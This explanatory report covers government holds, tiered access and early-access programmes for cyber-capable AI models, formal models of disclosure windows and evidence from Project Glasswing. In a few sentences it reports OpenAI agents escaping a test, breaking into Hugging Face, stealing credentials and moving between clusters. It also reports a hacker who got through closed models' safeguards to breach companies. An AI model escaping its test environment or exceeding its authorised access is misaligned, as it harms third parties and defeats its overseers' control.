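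On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, put the number at 20. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process "keeps the best tools" from the people who need them, including cyber defenders, and should not become the long-term default.

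*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both describe the arrangement as licensing in practice. They have a point, because although OpenAI formally had a choice, it made that choice two weeks after seeing its main rival lose two models.

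The Center for American Progress adds that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check which models it covers, how officials choose partners, or what a company must do to get a hold lifted. Anthropic eventually promised closer cooperation but also asked for a transparent process that applies equally to all leading developers.

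### How far Anthropic and OpenAI have converged

In April the two companies described their approaches as opposites. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release without safeguards that did not yet exist, and that the makers of the most important software should get it first. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* summarises OpenAI's view that treating such models as too dangerous for widespread defensive use, or restricting them to a few approved partners, is the wrong approach. Attackers could already do real harm with mid-range models, so OpenAI wanted to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI cyber researcher, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

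Both arguments have some force. A short list of approved users leaves out most of the people who maintain software, but a long one gives impostors more chances to gain access. The companies also disagreed partly because their models differed. Anthropic's model had a big lead in building exploits, while OpenAI had adapted GPT-5.4-Cyber mainly to refuse less. OpenAI could open its model to more people because it added less hacking capability.

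OpenAI's later behaviour supports this reading. In early August it delayed Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By November it restricted its most capable cyber model to organisations that had passed two rounds of approval, though it still let many more people apply for the lower tier.

Anthropic moved in the other direction, and by July both companies had a public model with filters and a more permissive version for vetted defenders, and were showing new models to the government before release. They still differed in how defenders gained access. OpenAI relied on applications and accepted individuals for the lower tier, while Anthropic had started with invited organisations and was still planning a broader application process.

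### When someone else publishes a comparable model

Both companies' restrictions lose much of their value if attackers can download a substitute. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills equal or close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3. He was criticising a competitor, and a few weeks earlier OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. GLM-5.3 was also well behind the best closed models at building exploits. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's simulated networks have since made the warning more persuasive.

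Once a comparable model is available to download, each form of release still controls something, though usually much less than before.

| Form of release | What it still controls | What it no longer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Small chosen group (Project Glasswing) | Who uses this developer's model, and the tools and credits that partners get with it | Whether attackers have the capability; the partners' head start is over |
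| Tiers by verified identity (Trusted Access for Cyber, Daybreak) | Misuse through the developer's own accounts, and any skill at which its model is still ahead | Attackers who would fail the identity check and download the other model instead |
| General release with filters (Fable 5) | What the public can do with this model, including attempts to distil it | Dangerous requests that people take to a model without filters |
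| Delay before publishing weights (GLM-5.3) | This model until publication, then only the developer's own service | The other model during the delay, and every downloaded copy of its own model afterwards |
| Government hold (June 2026 order) | Releases by companies that the government can compel or persuade | Models from developers abroad, and copies that people already have |

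## The argument for giving defenders early access

Once attackers can download a comparable model, a developer gains much less by restricting its own. The case for restricted release therefore rests mostly on the early-access window, the period in which chosen defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. The argument has four premises:

1. For some time, attackers lack a substitute, meaning any other model, stolen copy or resold access that would give them a comparable capability.
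2. Within that time, the chosen defenders can turn their access into protection on real machines.
3. That protection covers most of what attackers would otherwise damage.
4. The benefit is greater than the loss to defenders who have to wait.

### Objections to the four premises

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) rejects the first premise because he thinks attackers already have what they need. He describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, closed models that were no longer the best available. Their safeguards flagged ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks the same hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model, and he calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle".

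But as Commey notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), breaking into a poorly protected company is a different task from building an exploit for an unknown browser flaw, and an attacker can have a substitute for a withheld model in one task but not the other. Early access to Mythos Preview could do little about the break-ins Uren describes. The first premise could still hold for new exploits, where open-weight models were much further behind.

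The second premise requires more than finding flaws, because a flaw stays dangerous until users have installed the patch. In *Beyond Glasswing*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Patches also need careful testing, which is slow, because a faulty update can do damage of its own. In 2024, one from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. The second premise is most plausible for a company such as a browser maker, which writes its own patches and can send them to users automatically, and much less plausible for a hospital with old equipment and two IT staff.

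Hospitals, utilities and port authorities are also a problem for the third premise, because few of them were among Glasswing's initial partners. Ee and Kraprayoon call such institutions "trailing-edge organizations". Many have survived with weak security partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, and cheap AI attacks could remove that protection.

These organisations do benefit when someone else fixes software they use. A Linux patch protects a hospital outside Project Glasswing, provided the hospital installs it. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore suggest choosing some defenders for their reach, such as cloud providers and firms that run security for many customers, and others for the damage that an attack on them would do. But no outside partner can replace a weak password inside the hospital, and Larkspur stays vulnerable if none of the partners scans it.

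Defenders who have to wait cannot yet use the model to search their own code, some of which nobody else will ever look at. Everyone also gets the model's other benefits later, and outsiders cannot check what the developer says about it. But people without access still receive the patches, and a general release would have given attackers the model on the same day. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how much each group gains and how soon. Researchers have tried to work this out with formal models.

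### The best delay before disclosing a flaw

The theory of early access began with work on single software flaws. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies how long a coordinator such as CERT/CC should keep a flaw secret while the software's maker prepares a patch. In the paper's model, the coordinator sets the length of the secrecy period, and the maker then decides when to release its patch. Patching faster costs the maker more money, but its customers bear much of the damage from an attack, so without pressure it tends to patch too slowly.

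Each extra day that a flaw stays secret protects users who have no patch yet, but it also lets the software's maker put off writing one. The best disclosure deadline therefore gives the maker enough time to write a decent patch only if it works quickly.

Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, added a hacker who weighs costs against profits, and users who install an update only if it seems worth the trouble. In this model, publishing a flaw can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for zero-days cheaply. Such a hacker will attack whether or not anyone publishes the flaw, so secrecy protects users very little, while publication gives them an update to install. AI is making the search for zero-days cheap, which weakens the case for keeping any one flaw secret for long.

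Early access applies the same idea to a model that can find thousands of flaws. The AI developer takes the coordinator's place and decides how long attackers must wait, while the chosen defenders do the patching. However, Project Glasswing lacks the disclosure deadline that makes software makers hurry in the original scheme. It has no end date, so the only pressure on its partners is the prospect of a rival catching up.

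### Why equal access may not help defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models early access as a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and can release a new model to both sides at once, give it to the defender a chosen number of weeks before the attacker gets it, or withhold it from both. Anyone without the new model uses the previous one.

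The defender and the attacker then race over one to three flaws for 48 weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The patch then takes nine more weeks to reach every machine. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw, and its chance of success depends on the model it has. Once the attacker has a working exploit, it can do damage every week in proportion to the share of unpatched machines. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last week, assuming both sides always make their best move.

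Nobody has measured these weekly chances, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five different experts and estimate them from benchmark results. The simulated panel's estimates put Mythos Preview's chance of building an exploit in a given week at 26%, up from 14% for Opus 4.6, and its chance of writing a patch at 31%, up from 24%.

The average wait for a step, in weeks, is one divided by its chance of happening in a given week, so a step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average. Adding up the waits gives a rough timetable for a single flaw.

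| Who has which model | Average time to a working exploit | Average time to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the new model, the attacker saves 4.6 weeks and the defender saves only three. Installing the patch still takes nine weeks with either model. When only the defender gets the new model, the patch comes out before the exploit on average, but only by a week and a half.

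The full game, played over two flaws, gives a similar result. If both sides move from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent, but the defender's losses barely change, falling from 13.79 to 13.22. (One unit is a week's damage from a flaw that nobody has patched.) Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker stays on Opus 4.6, the defender's losses fall to 9.47.

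In the game, the best early-access window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which cut the defender's losses by 3.48 units, almost as much as if the attacker never got the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's restricted models on cyber ranges about 28 weeks after the April announcement, so a 24-week window starting at the announcement would have ended shortly before then. The 24-week result depends on a penalty of 0.05 units per week of delay, which Landolt and colleagues had to choose because no public data exist. A higher penalty shortens the best window. With one flaw in the game instead of two, the best window was 12 weeks.

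The case for having some early-access window is stronger than the case for any particular length. Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the weekly chances within the range of the panel's disagreement, and for each new model, an early-access window was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. This probably understates the uncertainty, because the panel was five copies of GPT-5.1, which are likely to share the same mistakes.

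Landolt and colleagues attribute the Red Queen's race to the defender's longer path, but their own estimates suggest that this is only part of the reason. When both sides use GPT-4o, the same sum gives about 35 weeks for the patch and 39 for the exploit, so the patch comes first on average despite the extra steps. The order reverses with later models because the panel thought those models had improved more at building exploits than at writing and testing patches. If a future model improved mainly at patching, giving it to both sides might well help the defender.

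The game's result depends mostly on two assumptions. First, the attacker cannot get the new model, or anything like it, until the date the developer chooses, which is the argument's first premise. Second, a single defender gets access on the first day, and its patches eventually reach every machine. This assumes the third and fourth premises, because no defender is left waiting and nothing is left uncovered. The game is therefore evidence only for the second premise, that better tools can give defenders a head start in installed patches.

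The model's other simplifications matter less because they don't create the benefit of going first. The defender can see everything the attacker is doing, which no real defender can, and this makes the defender too strong. The attacker cares only about causing damage and never about cost, which makes the harm too large.

### When restriction delays the wrong people

Commey's model includes two kinds of attacker, both of whom can look for substitutes. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can steal an AI model, buy resold access or distil a copy. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. A few selected defenders receive the AI model early, while a large, scattered population of maintainers and organisations must find their own substitutes while they wait.

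Suppose sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of s per year and ordinary defenders at a rate of d. The average wait is then 1/s years for attackers and 1/d years for defenders, and the chance that an attacker is still waiting after t years is e^(−st). Commey uses illustrative values of s = 0.95 and d = 0.70, which give average waits of about 13 months for attackers and 17 months for defenders.

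With those values, after a year of restriction, sophisticated attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and ordinary defenders have a 50% chance. Releasing the model on the first day would have raised both to 100%. The restriction therefore lowers the defenders' chance by 50 percentage points, but lowers the chance for the attackers it was meant to stop by only 39.

This happens whenever s is greater than d, provided the capability is equally useful to both sides. If it is much more useful for attack, release can still help the attackers more. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders. After a year, release adds 0.68 units of capability to the attackers and 0.61 to the defenders.

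Nobody has measured s or d, and s may not always be larger than d. If the substitute is an open-weight model, a hospital can download it on the same day as a criminal group. The attackers' advantage comes from using means of access that law-abiding defenders will not use, such as theft and fraudulent accounts, and from having the staff and hardware to run a very large model.

Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access followed by publication in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and immediate publication with almost no safeguards in 7%. These figures depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 8% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones.

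The amount of opportunistic misuse affected how often permanent control was the best option much more than how quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes. Permanent control was best in 2.5% of cases when there was little opportunistic misuse and in 38% when there was a lot. It was best in 25% of cases when sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes and in 13% when they were fastest.

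### The chance that protection comes first

The first two premises describe a race, and Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders win it. Let m be the rate at which a chosen defender gets protection installed, s the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and t the length of the window in years. The defender has to finish before the attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. The chance of that is

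m/(m+s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t)).

The first part, m/(m+s), is the chance that the defender would win a race with no time limit. If defenders work twice as fast as attackers, they win two times in three. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

The table uses Commey's s = 0.95. A deployment rate of m = 1 means installing protection takes a year on average, and m = 2 means six months. All the values are illustrative.

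| Length of window | Protection comes first, m = 1 | Protection comes first, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 35% |
| 6 months | 32% | 52% |
| 1 year | 44% | 64% |
| 2 years | 50% | 68% |
| No end | 51% | 68% |

Each extension of the window helps less than the last because the defender or the attackers have often finished before the extra time begins. With m = 2, one side has finished within six months in 77% of cases. Another six months can make a difference only in the other 23%, and the defender wins about half of those, so the extension adds 12 percentage points to the defender's chance of winning. Even with an unlimited window, the defender has a 32% chance of losing, because a developer cannot take away a substitute that attackers got from someone else.

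Faster deployment helps a defender more than a longer window does. A defender with m = 1 and a six-month window has a 32% chance of success. Doubling the window raises that to 44%, while doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 52%.

Attackers could get a substitute by several routes, which shortens their expected wait. Suppose that rival models, theft and resold access would each take three years on average, a rate of one third per year. The combined rate is one per year, so attackers would wait a year on average for the first one. If the developer eliminated theft, the combined rate would fall to two thirds per year. With m = 2 and a six-month window, the chance that protection comes first would rise only from 52% to 55%. Adding the rates assumes that the routes are independent, but one event, such as a leaked training method, might speed up several of them.

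Real substitutes may arrive faster than Commey's illustration assumes. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after six and a half months. If that were the average wait, s would be about 1.85, and the 52% would fall to 44%. This comparison is rough because the date a rival publishes a model is not the date a particular criminal group can use it.

The formula also treats a substitute as equally likely to appear in any week, including the first. That assumption suits theft and unauthorised access, but a rival usually needs months to build a model. If attackers were certain to have no substitute for six months, the chance with m = 2 would be 63% instead of 52%. But the same assumption also overstates defenders' speed, because it allows some of them to finish within days.

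The benefit shrinks further if early access reaches only some defenders. If the chosen defenders are responsible for half of what attackers would target, and each has a 52% chance of finishing in time, then on average only about a quarter of the targets are protected before attackers catch up.

### The case for wide release

People who favour wide release ask how much a new model adds to what attackers can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this marginal risk, the extra risk from publishing a model's weights compared with closed models or older technology. To estimate it, an analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and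 states the uncertainties and assumptions.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that open AI models posed a low marginal risk in the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had automated testing tools, defenders could use the same AI models, and no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open one. The finding depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on better models not greatly changing the balance between attack and defence.

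Two years of progress have made that finding out of date, but the method is still useful. Another open-weight model that only matched Kimi K3.1 Pro at attacking small networks would add little risk, but one that matched the best closed models at building exploits would add much more, because published tests do not show that any downloadable model can do that. Withholding a model because of abilities that attackers can already get from downloadable models mostly inconveniences defenders.

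The result depends on what the analyst compares the new model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether to compare it with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. If every developer uses the second baseline, each release can look nearly harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Five releases that each raise the risk by 10% would together raise it by 61%. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this a "boiling frog" effect and warns that one company's lower standards could lead many others to drop theirs at the same time.

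In July 2026, Hugging Face provided a practical argument for models that defenders can run themselves. OpenAI agents had broken into the company's systems, stolen credentials and moved between internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. To reconstruct what the agents had done, the security team needed a model to read real attack commands and exploit code.

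The safeguards on leading closed models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the team's requests. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which kept the attack data and the credentials in it inside the company. The team finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The attacking agents had not been blocked in this way because OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards.

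This is good evidence that filters on closed models can block urgent defensive work. It is weaker evidence that developers should publish their most capable models, because Hugging Face needed a model it could run privately, and a developer could supply one to vetted organisations without publishing it. Commey suggests either this or an emergency mode in which a developer relaxes the filters for an identified responder and keeps a detailed log. But either arrangement would have to be in place before an attack, whereas Hugging Face could download GLM-5.2 without asking anyone. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a model they can run privately ready, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

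Ee and Kraprayoon, who proposed something very like Project Glasswing in 2025, have a different complaint. They still think restricted access is useful, but argue that it isn't enough on its own. They compare it to a pandemic lockdown, which gives a country time but doesn't cure anyone. China largely kept Covid-19 out for two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the best Western ones and too few elderly people took them, so many people died when the restrictions ended.

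In their view, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. They want governments to back a programme that begins by deciding whom to help first. Energy, water, transport and communications would be among the first, along with software that many sectors share.

The programme would then adapt general models into tools for particular settings. At a water company, for example, engineers would test an AI agent on a simulated copy of the control system before using it on the real pumps. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospitals. Finally, the programme would distribute the tools and send engineers to work inside organisations that cannot afford to hire their own.

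This argument also counts against relying on wide release, because a hospital with nobody to run a model gains almost nothing from being allowed to download it. Ee and Kraprayoon describe ways to raise m in Commey's formula, and raising m also produces the largest gains in the illustrations above.

Developers can give defenders wide access to a model without publishing its weights. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, wants developers to offer their best hosted models to many more defenders and security companies, even if some attackers also get access. An attacker who uses a hosted model leaves a record of methods and targets that the developer can read later, and Saxe thinks this risk has deterred many attackers. Attackers who run GLM-5.2 privately avoid that risk. It evidently didn't deter the hacker in Uren's account, but a closed model at least leaves a record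 for investigators to examine.

### Opportunistic attackers and weights that nobody can recall

Commey's comparison of sophisticated attackers with ordinary defenders leaves out people who would never steal a model or run a network of false accounts. These opportunistic attackers have almost no chance of finding a substitute while a model is restricted, so publishing it gives them nearly all of its capability at once. In the illustration above, release adds close to 100 percentage points for them, compared with 39 for sophisticated attackers and 50 for ordinary defenders. If there are enough of them, the harm they do can outweigh what defenders gain. This concern has some basis in practice, since the models supplied much of the skill that Uren's hacker lacked.

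An expert can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but they might still stop some of these people. Commey assumes safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders, but nobody has measured either figure. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It did refuse most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, so its safeguards may deter a careless beginner but hardly anyone else.

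Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Commey's calculations support Papadatos. When both sides receive the weights on the same day, immediate publication beats early access only if defenders start using the model sooner than sophisticated attackers do.

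Publication also cannot be undone, as AISI points out, whereas a developer that waits can still publish later. This is a good reason to wait while nobody knows how dangerous a model is.

Waiting can also do permanent harm, because a hospital does not get back patient records it loses to a preventable attack. The argument that a release cannot be undone also applies mainly to the first model to reach a given level of skill. After someone has published that model, withholding a second can still limit how many people learn to use such a tool, but it cannot recall the copies attackers already have.

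## What early access achieved

The formal models of early access had to assume how fast defenders could use a new AI model to repair software. Project Glasswing has since provided some evidence. The most careful study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026, Queen Mary University of London), compared firms that had Claude Mythos Preview with firms that could not get it.

### The firms in the comparison

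Mosk collected the 176,384 flaws that received a CVE identifier and became public between January 2024 and October 2026. He added 720 flaws listed only in China's national database, all in Chinese products, and assigned each flaw to the firm whose product contains it. To identify the flaws attackers had used, he combined the catalogue from the US cyber defence agency CISA with a larger one from the security firm VulnCheck.

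Mosk's Glasswing group has 13 members: the eleven launch partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The comparison group consists of 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small makers of routers. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could have joined Glasswing. Outsiders can't tell which large Western firms, which might seem a more natural comparison, had the model after June, when Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations without naming them. Anthropic also bars Russian firms, but adding the nine in the data did not change the results, because they published only ten flaws during the year that Mosk compared.

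The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a firm with access goes from 30 published flaws a month to 90, while a Chinese firm goes from five to seven. The first count tripled and the second grew 1.4-fold. If the first count would also have grown 1.4-fold without the model, access multiplied it by 3 divided by 1.4, or a little more than two. Mosk made this comparison for all the firms together, over six months before and six months after the launch. He used logarithms to compare proportional growth rather than raw counts.

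### More flaws published, and no slower repair

The firms with access increased their published flaws by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more per firm each month. High-impact flaws, which Mosk defines as those with an above-median score for the damage they allow, rose by about 150%. The number of flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without an account roughly doubled.

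The raw increase was larger than the 120% estimate, with the average Glasswing firm publishing 29 flaws a month before the launch and 116 after it. The estimate is lower mainly because it gives every firm equal weight, and the firms differed a lot. Between June and September, Microsoft published 592 flaws a month, up from about 100 before the launch, and Google published 671, up from 70. The Linux Foundation's count hardly changed. A second method, which gives more weight to firms that publish many flaws, put the increase at about threefold.

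The additional published flaws seem to be nontrivial and newly found, rather than a backlog of old reports. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as memory errors, which AI models find most easily because a crash confirms them. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, whereas releasing old reports would have lengthened it. Finds credited to the firms' own security teams also rose from about four per firm each month to 32.

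To measure repair speed, Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers and notes when each fix comes out. Glasswing firms fixed these flaws no more slowly than other makers, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which had no access to the model, still took a median of one day to package fixes for their users. But both measures leave out flaws that firms have found but not yet fixed or published, and there may be thousands of these.

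### Fewer exploited flaws, or only a smaller share

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, a drop of about two thirds. The share can fall even if attackers exploit as many flaws as before, because the firms may be publishing more of them. For example, if the firms publish 400 flaws in a month and attackers exploit six, the share is 1.5%. If the firms later publish 1,200 in a month and attackers again exploit six, the share is 0.5%, which is two thirds lower.

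The real figures are similar. The Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk concludes that the share of flaws that were exploited fell because of dilution. Attackers were not using most of the extra flaws, and did not start using them once they were public.

That second part is good news, because public exploit code kept pace with the extra disclosures, so attackers had the means to exploit the additional flaws. However, the counts are small, so they rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall.

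It is harder to establish whether the partners found flaws before attackers would have. If they did, the number of zero-days in their products should eventually fall, but so far it has stayed at about four a month. Mosk expects a delay, since attackers had probably developed most of that period's zero-days before April. The share of flaws that were zero-days did fall, but it would have done so anyway, because many zero-days come to light only when somebody notices an attack, and flaws that a model finds by reading code never come to light that way. Mosk describes the fall in exploitation rates as "suggestive rather than established". The fall is statistically clear relative to the Chinese firms over one month but not three, and relative to large Western firms over three months but not one.

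This comparison also cannot show what Anthropic gained by keeping the model from attackers, because attackers lacked Mythos Preview whichever firm they were targeting. The study measures the effect of access on defenders and does not estimate how many attacks a general release in April would have caused.

### Where outside researchers went

Large software makers pay outside researchers to report flaws, through programs called bug bounties. These researchers had no access to Mythos Preview and now had to compete with security teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who were credited with reporting at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, compared with researchers who had never worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese makers, and were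 no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether.

If so, firms that had to wait for the model also got some of the benefit, because experienced researchers turned to their code instead. But the effect is small, at about one fewer flaw every two years in Glasswing firms' code for the 981 researchers who had done most of their work there. Their output on that code had already been falling gradually during 2025, so part of the decline may be unrelated to the launch.

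Total reports from outsiders to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Many of these reports may have come from newcomers using public AI tools, but the study doesn't test that.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Anthropic chose its partners because their software is important, so they differ from a typical Chinese router maker. Mosk reran the comparison in several ways to test how much the result depends on this difference.

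| Version of the comparison | Estimated change in published flaws |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | +120% |
| The same, allowing the Glasswing firms their own long-term trend | +99% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms he identified by name | about +90% |
| All Chinese firms, with a separate allowance for Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, April and May only | +40% |
| Imaginary launch one year earlier | −3%, no clear effect |

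The checks using an imaginary launch and a separate trend address fairly well the worry that big American firms were pulling ahead anyway. The result also holds when any one of the 13 firms is left out, so it doesn't depend on a single firm. It is unlikely to be due to chance, according to several statistical tests designed for small groups.

China's disclosure rules could also distort the comparison. Makers there must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. These rules date from 2021, and a constant difference between countries doesn't affect a comparison of growth rates. A tightening in spring 2026 would have distorted it, because Chinese counts would have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. Mosk found no sign of a tightening. After the launch, Chinese makers issued identifiers for 62 of their flaws a month, up from 46, and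 the share that independent bodies published without needing the makers' cooperation stayed about the same. This check would miss flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

The most serious doubt about the comparison is that Chinese firms lacked all of Anthropic's models, not just Mythos Preview, so the difference may not be due to Mythos Preview alone. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump in February, the month Opus 4.6 came out, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview dropped to 63%. That is probably too low, because it attributes any gains in March to Opus 4.6, and many partners already had Mythos Preview that month. But none of the estimates separates the effect of Mythos Preview from that of other strong American models released after April, which the Chinese firms also could not use.

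The increase was only 40% relative to large non-Chinese firms, and one of the two tests that Mosk reports leaves a real possibility that it was due to chance. Timing explains much of the gap between this result and the one for Chinese firms, because the comparison with non-Chinese firms had to stop in May, before most of the increase. The rise relative to Chinese firms was also modest at first, at 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, measured against February.

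Some of those 26 firms may also have had the model. Mosk's list includes Cloudflare, which Anthropic was already citing in May as an example of a partner's success. Access clearly led firms to find and publish more flaws, but the 120% figure depends on the Chinese comparison and probably includes some benefit from other American models.

None of these checks measures whether users installed the patches. Mosk's data end when the maker or the Linux distribution ships a fix, and many users take far longer to install it.

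### The partners' own counts

On 22 May, Anthropic announced that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra published flaws a month across the 13 firms it covers.

Both figures can be right, because Anthropic's count covers more firms and includes flaws that nobody had yet published. Some of those flaws will never appear in a public catalogue, because a company that repairs a service on its own servers has no patch for customers to install. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. In Mosk's data, Cloudflare published no flaws in April or May and about one a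 month over the summer. Outsiders cannot see how many of the 2,000 it has repaired.

Mozilla's result is more informative because it counts fixed flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers but did not see it find any new kinds of flaw. The security firm Palo Alto Networks said that AI models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, and gave OpenAI's models part of the credit. Mythos Preview also helped a bank among the partners stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

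By summer the increase was clear across the industry. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by 21 large organisations in June and about 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before the April announcement. The 21 include Oracle, Adobe, Samsung and others that were not launch partners. In Mosk's data, Oracle went from 28 flaws of all severities a month before the launch to more than 700 between June and September. Some of these companies may have joined the partners in June, and as with the May count, the totals don't show how much of the increase came from better models and how much from harder searching.

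### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic also searches open-source software for vulnerabilities itself and reports them to the maintainers. It publishes running totals on a dashboard and keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. Openwall (2026) preserved some of the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
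| Candidates the models produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws in May and 12% in November. But the number still waiting had tripled.

VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity is much harsher. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he counted 217 ledger entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The remaining entries were duplicates, withdrawn findings and reports that Anthropic had yet to send. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity compares the 217 fixed entries with all 37,966 candidates and calls the result "a staggering failure".

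The number of candidates is a poor measure because it includes every crash or suspicion that a model produced before anyone checked it, and maintainers have never heard of most of them. The count of 217 fixed flaws is also too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's numbers against the dashboard and pointed out that maintainers had released patches for 629 of the flaws, only 217 of which the ledger listed as "fixed". The ledger may lag behind because Anthropic reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure window closes.

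The choice of figure matters most for the trend. VulnCheck found just 15 new fixes between September and November. Over the same period, the dashboard's total of patched flaws rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) quoted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. But Anthropic also sent maintainers nearly 2,800 more reports in that time. Garrity exaggerates how little maintainers have repaired, but he is right that reports are growing far faster than repairs.

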